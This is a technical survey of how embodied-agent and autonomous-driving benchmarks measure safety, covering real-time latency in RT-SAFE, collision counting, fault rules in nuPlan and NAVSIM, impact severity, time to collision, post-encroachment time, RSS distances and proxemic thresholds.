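The models rank differently when the world keeps moving while they decide. Inkling had the fewest collisions when the world was frozen, whereas Fable had the fewest in real time, and Grok went from the third-lowest count to the highest. Small differences in collision counts between models mean little, however. When Xu and colleagues repeated eight routes with three seeds, DeepSeek averaged 55.1 collisions with a standard deviation of 19.3.

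The last column varies only by a factor of two, although total inference time per episode varies by a factor of nine. With every model, something collided with the agent about once every 20 to 40 seconds while it was computing. The real-time collision count therefore mostly reflects how long the agent stood in the street.

### Response time, number of decisions and reasoning effort

Xu and colleagues estimated each model's total inference time by multiplying its average response time by its average number of decisions across all three difficulty levels. This product explains 93.4% of the variation in collisions between the eight models, compared with 78.4% for response time alone. Inkling shows why the number of decisions matters. It responds slowly but needs fewer decisions than any other model because it favours long moves.

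However, this fit depends heavily on two models, DeepSeek and Grok, which each spend more than 2,000 seconds per episode on inference and have over 50 collisions. The other six models have between 19 and 28. Without DeepSeek and Grok, the same calculation explains only about 21% of the variation.

Varying one model's reasoning effort gives better evidence, because the model and the routes stay the same. Sonnet's collisions during actions fell from 24.3 per episode at low effort to 8.9 at its default and 1.8 at maximum, so more reasoning evidently helped it choose better moves. But from low to maximum effort, its response time rose from 3.5 to 24.2 seconds, and its collisions during inference rose from 13.9 to 44.7 per episode. Counting both kinds of collision, Sonnet was safest at its default effort, with 20.9 per episode.

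Across all eight models, raising effort from the default to the highest setting increased collisions from 40.7 to 62.0 per episode. Collisions during actions fell slightly, from 6.4 to 5.9, while those during inference rose from 34.3 to 56.1. The completion rate hardly changed, going from 94.1% to 94.8%, and the number of safe episodes fell from two to zero.

Answering faster does not always help either. At low effort, Fable responded in 2.8 seconds instead of 5.8, but it needed about twice as many decisions per episode (113.6), so its total inference time barely changed. Its collisions rose from 18.9 to 25.3.

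### Training an agent to live with a delay

Xu and colleagues also trained a small VLM, Qwen3.5-4B, using offline reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from stored episodes which actions lead to high reward. The reward included one point per metre of progress, a 10-point penalty for a contact during an action and a 5-point penalty for a contact during inference. The first 105 training episodes came from an expert program that could read pedestrians' velocities from the simulator. The researchers then collected 120 episodes from the trained agent and trained a new agent on both sets.

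On two maps kept out of training, the untrained model, given only the prompt, had 17.8 collisions per 100 metres of progress and a success rate of 25.0%. A version trained to imitate the expert had 6.7 collisions per 100 metres, and the final agent had 2.0. Both had a success rate of 87.5%.

All of them had a fixed delay of three seconds per decision, so the agent could not reduce its collisions by answering faster. But it moved 2.94 metres per decision instead of 0.62, so it needed about 34 decisions per 100 metres instead of 161. Contacts during inference fell by nearly the same factor, from about 7.0 to 1.5 per 100 metres. Contacts during actions fell roughly twentyfold, which suggests that the agent also learned to choose safer moves.

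These figures come from 16 tasks with two seeds each, in the easy setting. They show that training can reduce collisions under a delay, but they can't be compared with the eight larger models' results on the hard routes.

### What else differed between the two modes

The frozen and real-time runs also used different prompts. Xu and colleagues warned the agent in the real-time prompt that longer reasoning and longer moves increase exposure, while in the frozen prompt they explained that the world stops during reasoning. The share of 4-metre moves fell from 32.7% in the frozen runs to 15.2% in real time, and the number of decisions per episode rose from 46.4 to 59.7. They acknowledge that their comparison changes both the timing and the instructions.

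The extra decisions explain only a small part of the gap. The agents had 34.31 contacts during inference over 59.7 decisions, or about 0.57 per decision. At that rate, 46.4 decisions would still have led to about 27 contacts per episode, compared with none in the frozen world. Running both modes with both prompts would separate the two effects properly.

The benchmark's designers also chose some of the consequences. After a contact during an action, the agent spends six seconds recovering, and the program counts any further contacts in that time as part of the same action. One badly chosen move can therefore lead to several "active" collisions during recovery.

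The rule for traffic violations has a larger effect on the success rate. After each violation, the program places a vehicle 3 to 9 metres up the road and sends it forward at 4.5 m/s when the agent enters its path. In the hard real-time runs, it launched 52 of these vehicles and 17 hit the agent. Vehicle collisions ended 17 episodes, and the two counts match for every model, so ordinary traffic apparently ended none. These 17 collisions account for every failure to arrive, so the 94.1% completion rate depends on how the designers punish violations. The small rise from the frozen world, where 25 episodes ended in vehicle collisions, probably depends on this too.

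### Pedestrians who do not step aside

The 34.31 contacts during inference are hard to interpret without knowing whether pedestrians steer around the agent. The RT-SAFE appendix describes the pedestrians as "scripted" and walking at varied speeds, but does not mention them avoiding the agent.

RT-SAFE runs on the simulator described in *SimWorld* (Ren, Zhuang et al., 2025). The simulator's pedestrians turn gradually towards their next waypoint and take account of vehicles and traffic signals. *SimWorld* mentions "local avoidance at intersections" but does not specify whom the pedestrians avoid. In *SimWorld-Robotics* (2025), a related simulator, each pedestrian follows a preset path and waits at traffic lights. *Virtual Community* (2025), by contrast, has a rule that makes two pedestrians adjust their positions when they come too close to each other.

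RT-SAFE's pedestrians therefore probably walk into a robot standing in their way, at least between intersections. Most real pedestrians would walk around it, and one simulated pedestrian can add several contacts, so 34.31 is not an estimate of how many people a real robot would hit. NAVSIM's rule of ignoring contact while the agent stands still would remove nearly all of these contacts.

The 0.7% safe success rate has the same weakness, because one touch from a pedestrian who never looks makes an episode unsafe. The rise in collisions during actions, from 3.31 to 6.38, is stronger evidence that acting on old images causes harm, because the pedestrians were equally unyielding in the frozen world and the agent had usually chosen to move when these collisions happened.

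Still, ignoring every contact with a waiting robot would be too lenient. A robot that stands in the middle of a crossing for 40 seconds is an obstruction that a blind person or a running child may not avoid. A useful follow-up would give the pedestrians a simple avoidance rule and count each person once per encounter.

### Vehicles that keep rolling

RT-SAFE's agent stops to compute, so delay hardly affects its success rate, but a car usually keeps moving while its controller computes. Wang and colleagues tested their driving network on all 220 Bench2Drive routes with three seeds, adding a delay between each image and the resulting command. During the delay, the car kept its previous steering, throttle and brake settings.

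| Added delay | Distance covered at 50 km/h | Driving score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 m | 80.30 | 56.4% |
| 100 ms | 1.4 m | 75.62 | 52.1% |
| 500 ms | 6.9 m | 50.24 | 16.7% |
| 1,000 ms | 13.9 m | 11.32 | 0.9% |

A one-second delay, far shorter than any response time in RT-SAFE, made the network almost useless. But the longer delays also made it decide less often, because each decision had to take effect before the next began. With a one-second delay, it decided only once a second. With a 100-millisecond delay, it still decided its usual ten times a second, so the 4.7-point loss in that row is due to old information alone. *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network for Optimizing Latency-Accuracy Tradeoff in Autonomous Driving* (2026) includes a test that adds a 50-millisecond delay while keeping the 50-millisecond decision period, which better separates the effect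 of delay from that of deciding less often.

*DrivingBench* (Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler, 2026) had four general-purpose VLMs drive a real Toyota Corolla around a 127-metre course of cones. The car kept following its current command while the model prepared the next one, and braked if the current command expired. The median time from a model's previous tool call to its next driving command ranged from 4.9 seconds for Astra to 22.2 seconds for Fable. When the car accepted a command from Astra, it had typically driven about 4 metres since the camera took the image on which the command was based.

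Only Astra reached the finish zone, on its second attempt, in 4 minutes and 44 seconds. The safety driver ended the other ten attempts by braking. Delay was only part of the problem, since eight of the eleven attempts failed at the first corner, where the models misjudged which side of a line of cones to drive on. Each model had only one trial of up to three attempts, so the results are weak evidence for ranking them.

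Engineers can reduce the risk by separating slow reasoning from fast control. In Wang and colleagues' system, a large network on one processor updates its prediction of the scene once a second, while a smaller network on another uses current camera images to choose a path in about 110 milliseconds. *ROSE-Drive* (2026) does not run its driving models on about 71% of steps, while feedback control continues with current observations. RT-SAFE has no fast layer, so its results apply to a VLM in sole control and could be much worse than those of a robot that can step aside while the VLM is computing.

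### What to log

A latency figure needs a clear start and end. *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a test on a physical vehicle in which inference took a median of 1.03 seconds, within the 1.2-second deadline. But preparing the image took another 0.12 seconds, and turning the output into a plan the controller could use took 0.34 seconds, for a total of about 1.5 seconds. The log should cover the time from taking the image to starting the action, and record inference time separately.

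A benchmark should record the latency of every decision, because a single average can hide slow ones. *ROSE-Drive* lowered one driving model's median latency from 171.3 to 107.2 milliseconds, but the mean rose from 138.9 to 155.2 because occasional vision-language model updates took much longer. Researchers should report at least the median and the 95th percentile.

Latency also depends on the hardware, or on the serving interface when a company hosts the model. Grok took an average of 40.4 seconds per decision through OpenRouter in RT-SAFE, but a median of 12.5 seconds through Cursor in *DrivingBench*. Fable was faster in RT-SAFE, at 5.9 seconds compared with 22.2 in *DrivingBench*, although both teams ran it in Claude Code. The tasks, effort settings and definitions of latency also differed, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of the interface. Researchers should record all these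 details, including the hardware or interface, along with the date and model version, since a busy server could make the same model look less safe in real-time mode.

Researchers can make such results repeatable by recording the delays and replaying them in simulated time. *Software-Hardware Co-optimization for Modular E2E AV Paradigm* (2026) does something similar by skipping decision updates and holding the previous command for as many simulation steps as the computation would have taken. With 50-millisecond steps, a 180-millisecond computation would mean skipping three updates and holding the previous command for four steps.

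The log should list safety events during inference, action and recovery separately, with the time, the agent's speed and the identity of any person or object it touched. RT-SAFE already separates inference from action, though it counts recovery as part of the action. Adding identities would show whether 34 contacts involved 34 different pedestrians or three who walked into the robot repeatedly.

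## Detecting collisions and assigning fault

Before a benchmark can report how many collisions occurred, its designers have to define contact, decide when two contacts belong to the same event, and choose which collisions count against the agent.

### Overlapping outlines and physical contact

The simplest detector gives every object an outline on the ground, usually a rectangle called a bounding box, and checks at each time step whether the ego vehicle's outline overlaps another. *NAVSIM* simulates scenes this way in a bird's-eye view, at ten steps a second. Overlapping outlines have no physical effect on each other, so the recorded car drives on through the ego vehicle.

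Collision checks at fixed intervals can miss a brief contact. If the checks are 0.1 seconds apart, two cars closing at 100 km/h get 2.8 metres closer between checks, so their corners can overlap and separate again without being detected.

A bounding box can also be larger than the car inside it. Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) restate nuPlan's metrics in *More Than Meets the Eye?* and give this as a reason nuPlan lets a corner of the box go 0.3 metres beyond the drivable area without penalty. They mention no such allowance for collisions.

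The choice of outline matters even more for people. In *Learning Social Robot Navigation By Sensing Human Legs*, Vaglio, Garulli and colleagues (2026) record a collision when their robot, a disc of radius 20 centimetres, touches a pedestrian's shoe. Many crowd simulators instead treat the whole person as a disc. If the robot's centre passes 50 centimetres to the side of a standing person's centre, the robot overlaps a body disc of radius 40 centimetres by 10 centimetres but clears the nearer shoe by about 10 centimetres. The better outline depends on the robot's height, because an ankle-high robot can pass under a hip or a hand that a taller one would hit.

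A simulator's physics engine, which computes forces, can report each contact and how much momentum it transferred. CARLA's *Driving Benchmark Performance Metrics* describes an early benchmark that counted a collision only if its impact exceeded a threshold. This excludes trivial taps, but it can also exclude collisions with pedestrians, who are much lighter than cars and so receive less momentum at the same impact speed. If a 1,500-kilogram car hits a 75-kilogram pedestrian at 1 m/s and the two move on together, the impact transfers about 71 kg·m/s, compared with 750 if the car hits a parked car of equal weight. With a single threshold of 400, hitting the parked car would count from about 2 km/h, but hitting the pedestrian only from about 20 km/h. CARLA's benchmark kept separate counts for vehicles, pedestrians and everything else, which at least makes it possible to set a lower threshold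 for pedestrians.

### Counting one scrape

Suppose a car scrapes at 5 m/s along a 10-metre barrier made of five separate 2-metre pieces. It bounces off three times, touching the barrier from 0 to 0.4 seconds, 0.5 to 1.0, 1.1 to 1.6 and 1.7 to 2.0.

| Counting rule | Collisions |
|---|---|
| Each time step with contact, at ten steps a second | 17 |
| Each piece of barrier | 5 |
| Each new contact | 4 |
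| Each new contact, except within one second of the last one counted | 2 |
| One event for all contacts less than one second apart | 1 |
| Only the first contact | 1 |

Woven Planet's *l5kit.evaluation.metrics module*, part of a toolkit for testing driving software on recorded traffic, applies the last rule. One of its functions returns the first collision it finds and then stops.

The rules that give low counts can hide real collisions. A one-second pause in counting that applies to every object would miss a pedestrian hit half a second after the barrier. Allowing only one event per object would miss the second impact if a car knocked somebody down and then reversed over them. A better rule merges contacts only if they involve the same object and happen close together, and it treats the pieces of a barrier as one object. The log should also record how long each collision lasts, since two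 seconds of scraping and a brief tap would otherwise look the same.

### Sliding along walls

Many indoor simulators do not record when an agent scrapes a wall. Habitat, which indoor navigation researchers often use, has a setting called sliding. When an agent steps into a wall at an angle, sliding lets it keep the part of the movement that runs parallel to the wall, so a 25-centimetre step at 30 degrees to the wall becomes a 21.7-centimetre step along it. With sliding off, the agent stops where it hits the wall.

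Sliding along obstacles makes training easier because a slight misjudgement doesn't leave the agent stuck on a door frame. But the agent can also learn to press against a wall and follow it without lowering its success rate or SPL. A real robot that did this might damage itself or jam. Whether sliding is enabled also affects how well simulator scores predict a real robot's performance.

The simulator's own contact signal detects sliding more reliably than comparing each movement with the command. A program that flags steps shorter than 90% of the commanded distance would catch the step at 30 degrees, which covers 87%, but would miss one at 15 degrees, which covers 97%. Papers on indoor navigation should state whether sliding was on and count contacts in either case.

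### What the agent hit

A collision record needs to include what the agent hit, because an agent that often hits obstacles may rarely hit people. *End-to-End Safe Social Navigation via Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Perception* (Van Der Meer, Garulli and colleagues, 2026) counts the two separately in tests of robots in simulated crowds, though either kind of collision fails the episode. In the first set of tests, the navigation method SARL* hit a person in 0.2% of episodes and an obstacle in 23.2%. A combined rate of 23.4% would have made it look far more dangerous to pedestrians than it was.

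The labels can also mislead. In the second set of tests, the researchers replaced the static obstacles with simulated people standing still. CADRL, an older method, ran into one of them in 36.3% of episodes, but the results list these as obstacle collisions and give CADRL a human collision rate of 0.0%. Van Der Meer and colleagues explain that the perception network sometimes failed to recognise motionless people, which a robot would need to do to pass a queue.

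Collision measures also depend on whether the episode continues after a collision. In both crowd studies a collision ends the episode, so each episode can contain at most one, and the collision rate is the share of episodes with a collision. This rate can't be compared with RT-SAFE's contacts per episode, because in RT-SAFE only a collision with a vehicle ends the run immediately.

### Fault in nuPlan and NAVSIM

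Simulators that replay recorded traffic need a rule for assigning fault because the recorded cars can't react to the agent. Suppose a recorded car is 12 metres behind the ego vehicle and both are travelling at 10 m/s. If the agent brakes at 3 m/s² where the human driver did not, the recorded car hits the ego vehicle 2.8 seconds later, though a real driver would probably have braked.

nuPlan and NAVSIM therefore sort collisions by speed, direction and position. The rules amount to a short series of checks:

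1. If the ego vehicle is standing still, it is not at fault.
2. If it is moving and the other party or object is standing still, it is at fault.
3. If both are moving and the other party is behind, the ego vehicle is not at fault.
4. If the front of the ego vehicle makes contact, it is at fault.
5. If the contact is at the side, the ego vehicle is at fault only if its position is doubtful, which in NAVSIM means that it is in an intersection or in more than one lane.

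Fault can depend on the exact thresholds. Autoware, an open-source driving system, includes its own version of NAVSIM's second score. Autoware Foundation's *epdms metrics* sets the limit for "stopped" at 0.05 m/s and the limit for "behind" at 150 degrees from straight ahead. A car rolling through an intersection at 0.1 m/s when another clips its side is therefore at fault, whereas a stationary car is not. If the program measures the angle from the rear axle, a car whose centre is 3.4 metres back and 1.7 metres to one side is at 153 degrees, so it counts as behind. At 2.5 metres back, it is at 146 degrees, and the contact becomes a side collision, for which an agent changing lanes would be at fault.

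Toolkits also define front collisions differently. Woven Planet's function classifies a collision by the edge of the ego vehicle that has the longest overlap with the other car. If the overlap covers 0.3 metres of the front and 1.2 metres of the left side, the function records a side collision. Under a rule that checks the front bumper first, the same contact is a front collision and the agent is at fault.

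After assigning fault, nuPlan multiplies the rest of the score by one of three values. According to Song and colleagues, the value is 1 if the agent had no at-fault collisions, 0.5 if it had one with an object such as a traffic cone, and 0 if it hit a vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist, or several objects. NAVSIM also uses 0 for road users and 0.5 for static objects, but its paper describes no lower value for hitting several objects. An agent that knocks over two cones would therefore get 0 in nuPlan and 0.5 in NAVSIM. In nuPlan, the scraped barrier could halve the agent's score or reduce it to 0, depending on whether the map contains one long barrier or five short ones. Hitting a parked car gives 0 in both benchmarks because it counts as a vehicle.

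NAVSIM's second version adds a human-reference filter. According to *MORE* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the agent receives 1 on any measure where the recorded human driver scored 0. The rule compares scores rather than events, so in principle an agent that hit a pedestrian could escape the penalty because the human's recorded path clipped a car. This should hardly ever happen on the standard test set, because NAVSIM's designers removed scenes where the human's path scored below 0.8, and the human driver has a perfect collision record in the rest.

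Ignoring collisions from behind has a larger effect. *NAVSIM* acknowledges that the scene behind the car matters little to the score and lists the fault rules among the parts that need improvement. An agent with only a wide front view scored 83.8, while UniAD, with cameras all around the car, scored 83.4. This difference is within the variation between training runs, since three runs of a single agent ranged from 83.3 to 84.4. The two networks also differ in design, but the result is consistent with agents gaining little from seeing behind the car.

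### Active and passive collisions in crowds

Crowd-navigation researchers classify collisions more simply. Vaglio and colleagues call a collision with a pedestrian active if the robot was moving faster than 0.1 m/s and the pedestrian was in a zone directly ahead of it, 1.5 metres deep and 90 degrees wide. In these cases, the robot could have stopped but kept going. Any other contact with a pedestrian is passive.

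A passive collision usually means that a person walked into the robot, but the term also covers a robot that turns at full speed and clips somebody 50 degrees to its left, because that person was outside the zone. The active collision rate also includes collisions with static obstacles.

| Method | Reached goal | Active collision | Passive collision | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CALF, trained on simulated legs and shoes | 95.1% | 3.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
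| CALF, trained on people as discs | 73.1% | 24.5% | 2.3% | 0.0% |
| DWA, a classical planner | 77.7% | 0.9% | 1.2% | 20.1% |

Vaglio and colleagues, who developed the CALF network, tested eight methods, and the passive collision rate stayed between 0.9% and 2.6% for all of them. These rates were low partly because the pedestrians saw the robot and reacted to it in the tests, although they had ignored it during training. The same robots would probably have many more passive collisions in a simulator whose pedestrians never step aside.

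In RT-SAFE, by contrast, a contact is "passive" if it happens during inference, when the agent is standing still. Its passive contacts with pedestrians would therefore also be passive in the crowd-navigation sense. But if somebody walks into the robot's back during a move, the collision is active in RT-SAFE and passive for Vaglio and colleagues.

CALF's training penalties depend heavily on who is at fault. The robot loses 50 points for an active collision, 30 for hitting an obstacle, 9 for running out of time and only 3.5 for a passive collision. A robot stuck in a crowd therefore scores better if somebody walks into it than if it runs out of time. CALF's low rate of passive collisions gives no sign that it learned to exploit this, but a robot in a denser crowd might.

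### Who gets the blame

The table applies both sets of rules to some awkward cases, treating the cars as if the active and passive rule covered them too.

| Case | nuPlan and NAVSIM | Active or passive |
|---|---|---|
| A car brakes for no reason and the car behind runs into it | Not at fault | Passive |
| A robot stops in a pedestrian's path and the pedestrian walks into it | Not at fault | Passive |
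| A car with a green light hits a red-light runner with its front | At fault | Active |
| The red-light runner hits that car's side in the junction | At fault | Passive |
| Another car drifts into the side of a car that is keeping to its lane | Not at fault | Passive |

Excusing the front car in a rear-end collision hides the dangerous habit of braking for no reason. Under nuPlan's rules, as Song and colleagues describe them, braking harder than 4.05 m/s² fails the comfort check, worth 2 of the 21 points in the weighted part of the score. An agent that brakes this hard and is hit from behind loses about 10% for comfort and perhaps a little for lost progress, but nothing for the crash. If it brakes more gently, it may pass the comfort check as well. A benchmark could catch this habit by checking whether the agent had a reason to brake, such as an obstacle or a signal ahead.

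Whether a stationary robot is at fault depends on when it stopped. A robot that has stood in the same place for a minute is an ordinary obstacle, but one that drives into a pedestrian's path and stops half a metre away gives a person walking at 1.4 m/s about 0.36 seconds to react. Under both rules, neither robot is at fault, because both were stationary on contact. Also checking the robot's speed one or two seconds before contact would distinguish the two cases. Van Der Meer and colleagues avoid the problem by failing every episode in which the robot touches a person, but this also penalises the robot for collisions caused by an inattentive pedestrian.

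nuPlan and NAVSIM hold a lawfully driving agent at fault for colliding with a red-light runner at a junction, but not for colliding with a car that drifts into its lane, whether or not it could have avoided the crash. An agent approaching the junction at 50 km/h needs about 28 metres to stop, including one second to react. It should be able to avoid the collision if it can see the red-light runner from 40 metres away, but it cannot stop in time from 20 metres. A collision gets the same score in either case. In its lane, the agent is not held at fault even if it does nothing while another car drifts towards it for three seconds.

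A legal test of fault would excuse the driver with the green light in every version, so the benchmark would give no credit for defensive driving. Responsibility-sensitive safety, a set of formulas for safe distances and proper responses, attempts to set a more precise standard. Waymo's comparison with an attentive reference driver comes closer to measuring whether a competent driver could have prevented the crash, which is what matters here.

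No single rule handles all five cases well, so the log should contain every contact, with the fault label in a separate field. Other researchers can then apply a different rule without rerunning the agent.

### How hard the agent hit

A collision count gives a touch at walking pace the same weight as a fatal impact. nuPlan and NAVSIM distinguish road users from objects but do not account for speed. The early CARLA benchmark used impact strength only to decide whether a collision counted. Vaglio and colleagues increase the penalty for coming too close to a person as the robot speeds up, but their penalty for an active collision is 50 points at any speed.

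For people inside vehicles, engineers usually measure severity by delta-V, the change in a vehicle's velocity during the crash. If two vehicles with masses $m_1$ and $m_2$ meet at a closing speed $v$ and move on together, the change for the first is

$$\Delta v_1 = \frac{m_2}{m_1 + m_2}\, v$$

When a 1,500-kilogram car hits a stationary 12,000-kilogram bus at 50 km/h, the car's velocity changes by 44 km/h and the bus's by 6 km/h. The car's change in velocity, or delta-V, is a poor measure of harm to a pedestrian, because a car that hits a 75-kilogram person at 48 km/h slows down by only about 2 km/h. Foretellix's *Introduction to Safety Metrics*, the documentation of a commercial testing tool, therefore uses delta-V when vehicles collide with each other and the vehicle's speed when one hits a vulnerable road user. The tool sorts crashes into four classes, from S0 (no injury) to S3 (life-threatening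 or fatal injury).

An injury-risk curve gives a probability instead of a class. Analysts fit such curves to records of real crashes, often in the form

$$P(\text{death}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,a - bv}}$$

where $v$ is the impact speed in km/h. With the illustrative values $a = 7$ and $b = 0.09$, a pedestrian has a 0.5% risk of dying at 20 km/h and a 6.4% risk at 48 km/h. An agent that hits ten pedestrians at 20 km/h would then cause 0.05 expected deaths, while one that hits two at 48 km/h would cause 0.13. The first agent has five times as many collisions but fewer than half as many expected deaths.

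Among the tests discussed so far, Waymo's comes closest to this approach, because it estimates the risk of serious injury as well as counting collisions. Public benchmarks could do something similar by recording the speed of both parties at first contact, which even a bird's-eye simulator computes. The result would depend on the choice of curve. A curve for adults hit by cars may underestimate the danger to a child or an elderly person, and it doesn't apply to a 30 kg delivery robot that knocks somebody over at 2 m/s.

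## Measuring safe distance and near misses

In many tests, collisions are too rare to show which agent is safer. *RESONATE* (Trepella, Ostuni and colleagues, 2026) tested eight navigation programs on a wheeled robot that moved among volunteers in a laboratory. In 320 runs the robot hit a person seven times, an average of less than once per program. Motion-capture cameras recorded everyone's position throughout, so the distance between the robot and people could also be measured in runs without a collision. Even with only five runs per program in each situation, these distances differed significantly between programs in two of the eight situations.

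Near misses give researchers more events to count than collisions do. If an agent has a near miss in 2% of its encounters and a collision in 0.02%, a test with 1,000 encounters will contain about 20 near misses and probably no collisions. Counting near misses also captures risky behaviour that didn't cause a collision only because the agent was lucky, such as turning left half a second ahead of an oncoming car that would have hit it at a slightly higher speed.

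Methods with fewer near misses do not always collide less, though. *Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling* (Yao, Zhang et al., 2025) compared several methods in a simulated crowd of 20 people. ORCA, a classical rule-based method, moved into people's upcoming positions least often (1.10% of time steps) but had the highest collision rate (27.52% of episodes). The paper's own network intruded in 2.72% of time steps but collided in only 2.93% of episodes. ORCA probably collided so often because it relies on other people to do part of the avoiding, and these simulated pedestrians ignored the robot. Benchmarks should therefore report both near misses and collisions.

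### Time to collision

For a car following another in the same lane, time to collision is the gap divided by the closing speed:

$$\text{TTC} = \frac{\text{gap}}{v_{\text{rear}} - v_{\text{front}}} \quad \text{if } v_{\text{rear}} > v_{\text{front}}, \text{ otherwise infinite}$$

A car travelling at 20 m/s, 30 metres behind one travelling at 10 m/s, has a time to collision (TTC) of 3 seconds. When paths cross, the program moves both vehicles' outlines forward at their current speed and heading and finds the first overlap. If the outlines never overlap, the TTC is infinite, as *LLM-Assist* (2024) reports in describing nuPlan's metrics.

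In nuPlan's check, according to *ASSCG* (2026), the agent scores 1 if the TTC is above 0.95 seconds. (How much a failure costs depends on the weight of this check in the total score.)

At 50 km/h, a car covers 13.2 metres in the threshold time of 0.95 seconds, but it needs 13.8 metres to stop if it brakes at 7 m/s². A car heading for a stationary obstacle at this speed therefore passes the check until braking can no longer prevent the crash. At 30 km/h, the car fails the check 7.9 metres from the obstacle and needs only 5 metres to stop.

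A short threshold makes the assumption of constant heading more reasonable. A car in a fairly sharp bend, with a sideways acceleration of 3 m/s², strays about 1.4 metres from a straight line in 0.95 seconds. Over three seconds it would stray more than 10 metres, so a longer threshold would produce many false alarms with cars in neighbouring lanes.

The assumption of constant speed is a bigger problem. Suppose two cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), one 5 metres behind the other. The gap is constant, so the TTC is infinite and the rear car passes the TTC check. But if the front car brakes at 8 m/s² and the rear car starts braking at 4 m/s² half a second later, they collide about 1.2 seconds after the front car began to brake, with a speed difference of about 25 km/h. The TTC falls below 0.95 seconds only 0.7 seconds before contact.

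The same check can fail a harmless stop. If a car brakes at a constant rate $b$ and comes to rest a distance $g$ behind a standing car, its lowest TTC on the way is

$$\text{TTC}_{\min} = \sqrt{\frac{2g}{b}}$$

For a gentle stop at 3 m/s² that ends 1 metre behind a queue, this gives 0.82 seconds, reached when the car is moving at about 9 km/h. A program that applied nuPlan's threshold at every moment would penalise this driver but pass the driver following 5 metres behind at 72 km/h.

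### Post-encroachment time

Post-encroachment time (PET), the half second between the cars in the narrow left turn, needs no prediction. For any shared patch of road, it is

$$\text{PET} = t_{\text{second party arrives}} - t_{\text{first party leaves}}$$

A program can compute this measure from the recorded movements once the encounter is over. Because those movements include any emergency braking, the measure can make a dangerous turn look safe.

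Post-encroachment time (PET) can understate the danger of a turn when the other driver brakes. For example, a car turning left might take 2.5 seconds to clear the area where its path crosses that of an oncoming car. The oncoming car is 35 metres from that area when the turn begins, travelling at 50 km/h. If its driver does nothing, it arrives after 2.52 seconds and the PET is 0.02 seconds. If the driver starts braking at 4 m/s² after one second, the PET rises to about 0.75 seconds. If the driver brakes at 6 m/s² instead, the car stops before the crossing area, so there is no PET and the turn is missing from the statistics, even though it was equally reckless in all three cases. A benchmark that uses PET should therefore also log how hard the other party had to brake.

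PET is useful mainly where paths cross. In a single lane, the nearest equivalent is the time gap, the distance to the car in front divided by the follower's speed. For the two cars at 20 m/s, the time gap is 0.25 seconds, short enough to show the danger that TTC misses. *NuPlan* (2021), which first proposed the benchmark, listed both the time gap and TTC, but the later closed-loop score kept only TTC.

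### The safe distance in RSS

Responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposed in 2017, starts from a worst case. The front car brakes as hard as it plausibly can. The rear car keeps accelerating throughout its response time and then brakes at a modest rate. RSS calls the gap safe if the rear car still stops without touching the front one:

$$d_{\min} = \max\left(0,\; v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_r} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}\right)$$

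Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, $\rho$ is the response time, $a$ is the rear car's maximum acceleration during that time, $b_r$ is the rear car's minimum braking rate, and $b_f$ is the front car's maximum expected braking rate.

The two cars are both travelling at 20 m/s. The rear car accelerates at 3 m/s² during a response time of 0.5 seconds and then brakes at 4 m/s², while the front car brakes at 8 m/s². The first three terms are 10, 0.4 and 57.8 metres, and subtracting the fourth, 25 metres, gives a safe distance of about 43 metres. A gap of 5 metres is therefore far too short. If the rear car brakes at 6 m/s² instead of 4, the safe distance falls to about 24 metres.

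The next table shows how much the other constants matter. All rows are for two cars at 20 m/s, and the last column applies each set of constants to a 30-metre gap.

| Response time | Own acceleration | Own braking | Braking ahead | Safe distance | Is 30 m enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 s | 3 m/s² | 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 63 m | No |
| 0.5 s | 3 m/s² | 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 43 m | No |
| 0.5 s | 3 m/s² | 6 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 24 m | Yes |
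| 0.5 s | 3 m/s² | 4 m/s² | 4 m/s² | 18 m | Yes |
| 0.5 s | 0 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 10 m | Yes |

More than half of the 43 metres comes from assuming that the front car brakes twice as hard as the rear one. If both brake at 4 m/s², as they might on a wet road, 18 metres is enough. A gap of 5 metres is too short in every row, so it counts as a violation under every reasonable choice of constants. Whether 30 metres is a violation depends entirely on that choice, so a count of "RSS violations" means little unless the benchmark also reports its constants.

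RSS also covers cut-ins, where another car suddenly shrinks the gap through no fault of the car behind. It then requires the rear car to respond in time and brake at a rate of at least $b_r$. If a benchmark penalised every moment below the safe distance, it would penalise the rear car for the other car's cut-in.

### Where personal space begins

Robots that move among pedestrians are usually slow, and people can be uncomfortable long before they are in danger. Researchers often draw on the anthropologist Edward Hall, who in the 1960s described the distances people keep from one another. In the version that Trepella and colleagues use, the intimate zone extends to 0.45 metres, the personal zone to 1.2 metres and the social zone to 3.6 metres, with the public zone beyond. Hall's zones describe distances between people, so applying them to robots assumes that they also hold between people and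 robots.

Three other recent papers use different thresholds for safe distance. *Towards Socially Compliant Navigation in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Proxemics-Based Reward Modeling* (Soualhi, Saraydaryan and Matignon, 2026) trained robots to keep their distance in simulated crowds. *FLUX* (Gong, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) introduced a navigation network and a benchmark for it called DynBench. *SONG* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) built a benchmark with photorealistic scenes and people.

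| Work | Line | What happens when the robot crosses it |
|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues | 0.25 m | The robot incurs a cost during training |
| Soualhi and colleagues | 0.25 m and 0.45 m | The time counts as "intimate" or "personal" intrusion |
| Gong and colleagues | 0.45 m | The benchmark counts a collision |
| Huang and colleagues | 0.5 m | The step lowers "personal space compliance" |
| Gong and colleagues | 1.2 m | The time counts against "social compliance" |

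Papers also use different names for the same distance. If a robot passes 0.4 metres from a person, Soualhi and colleagues would say it has entered the personal zone, while Trepella and colleagues would say it has entered the intimate zone. Gong and colleagues would record a collision, although they describe their collision count as a proxy for the risk of physical contact. Readers who compare this count with collision rates from other benchmarks would greatly overestimate how often DynBench's robots hit people.

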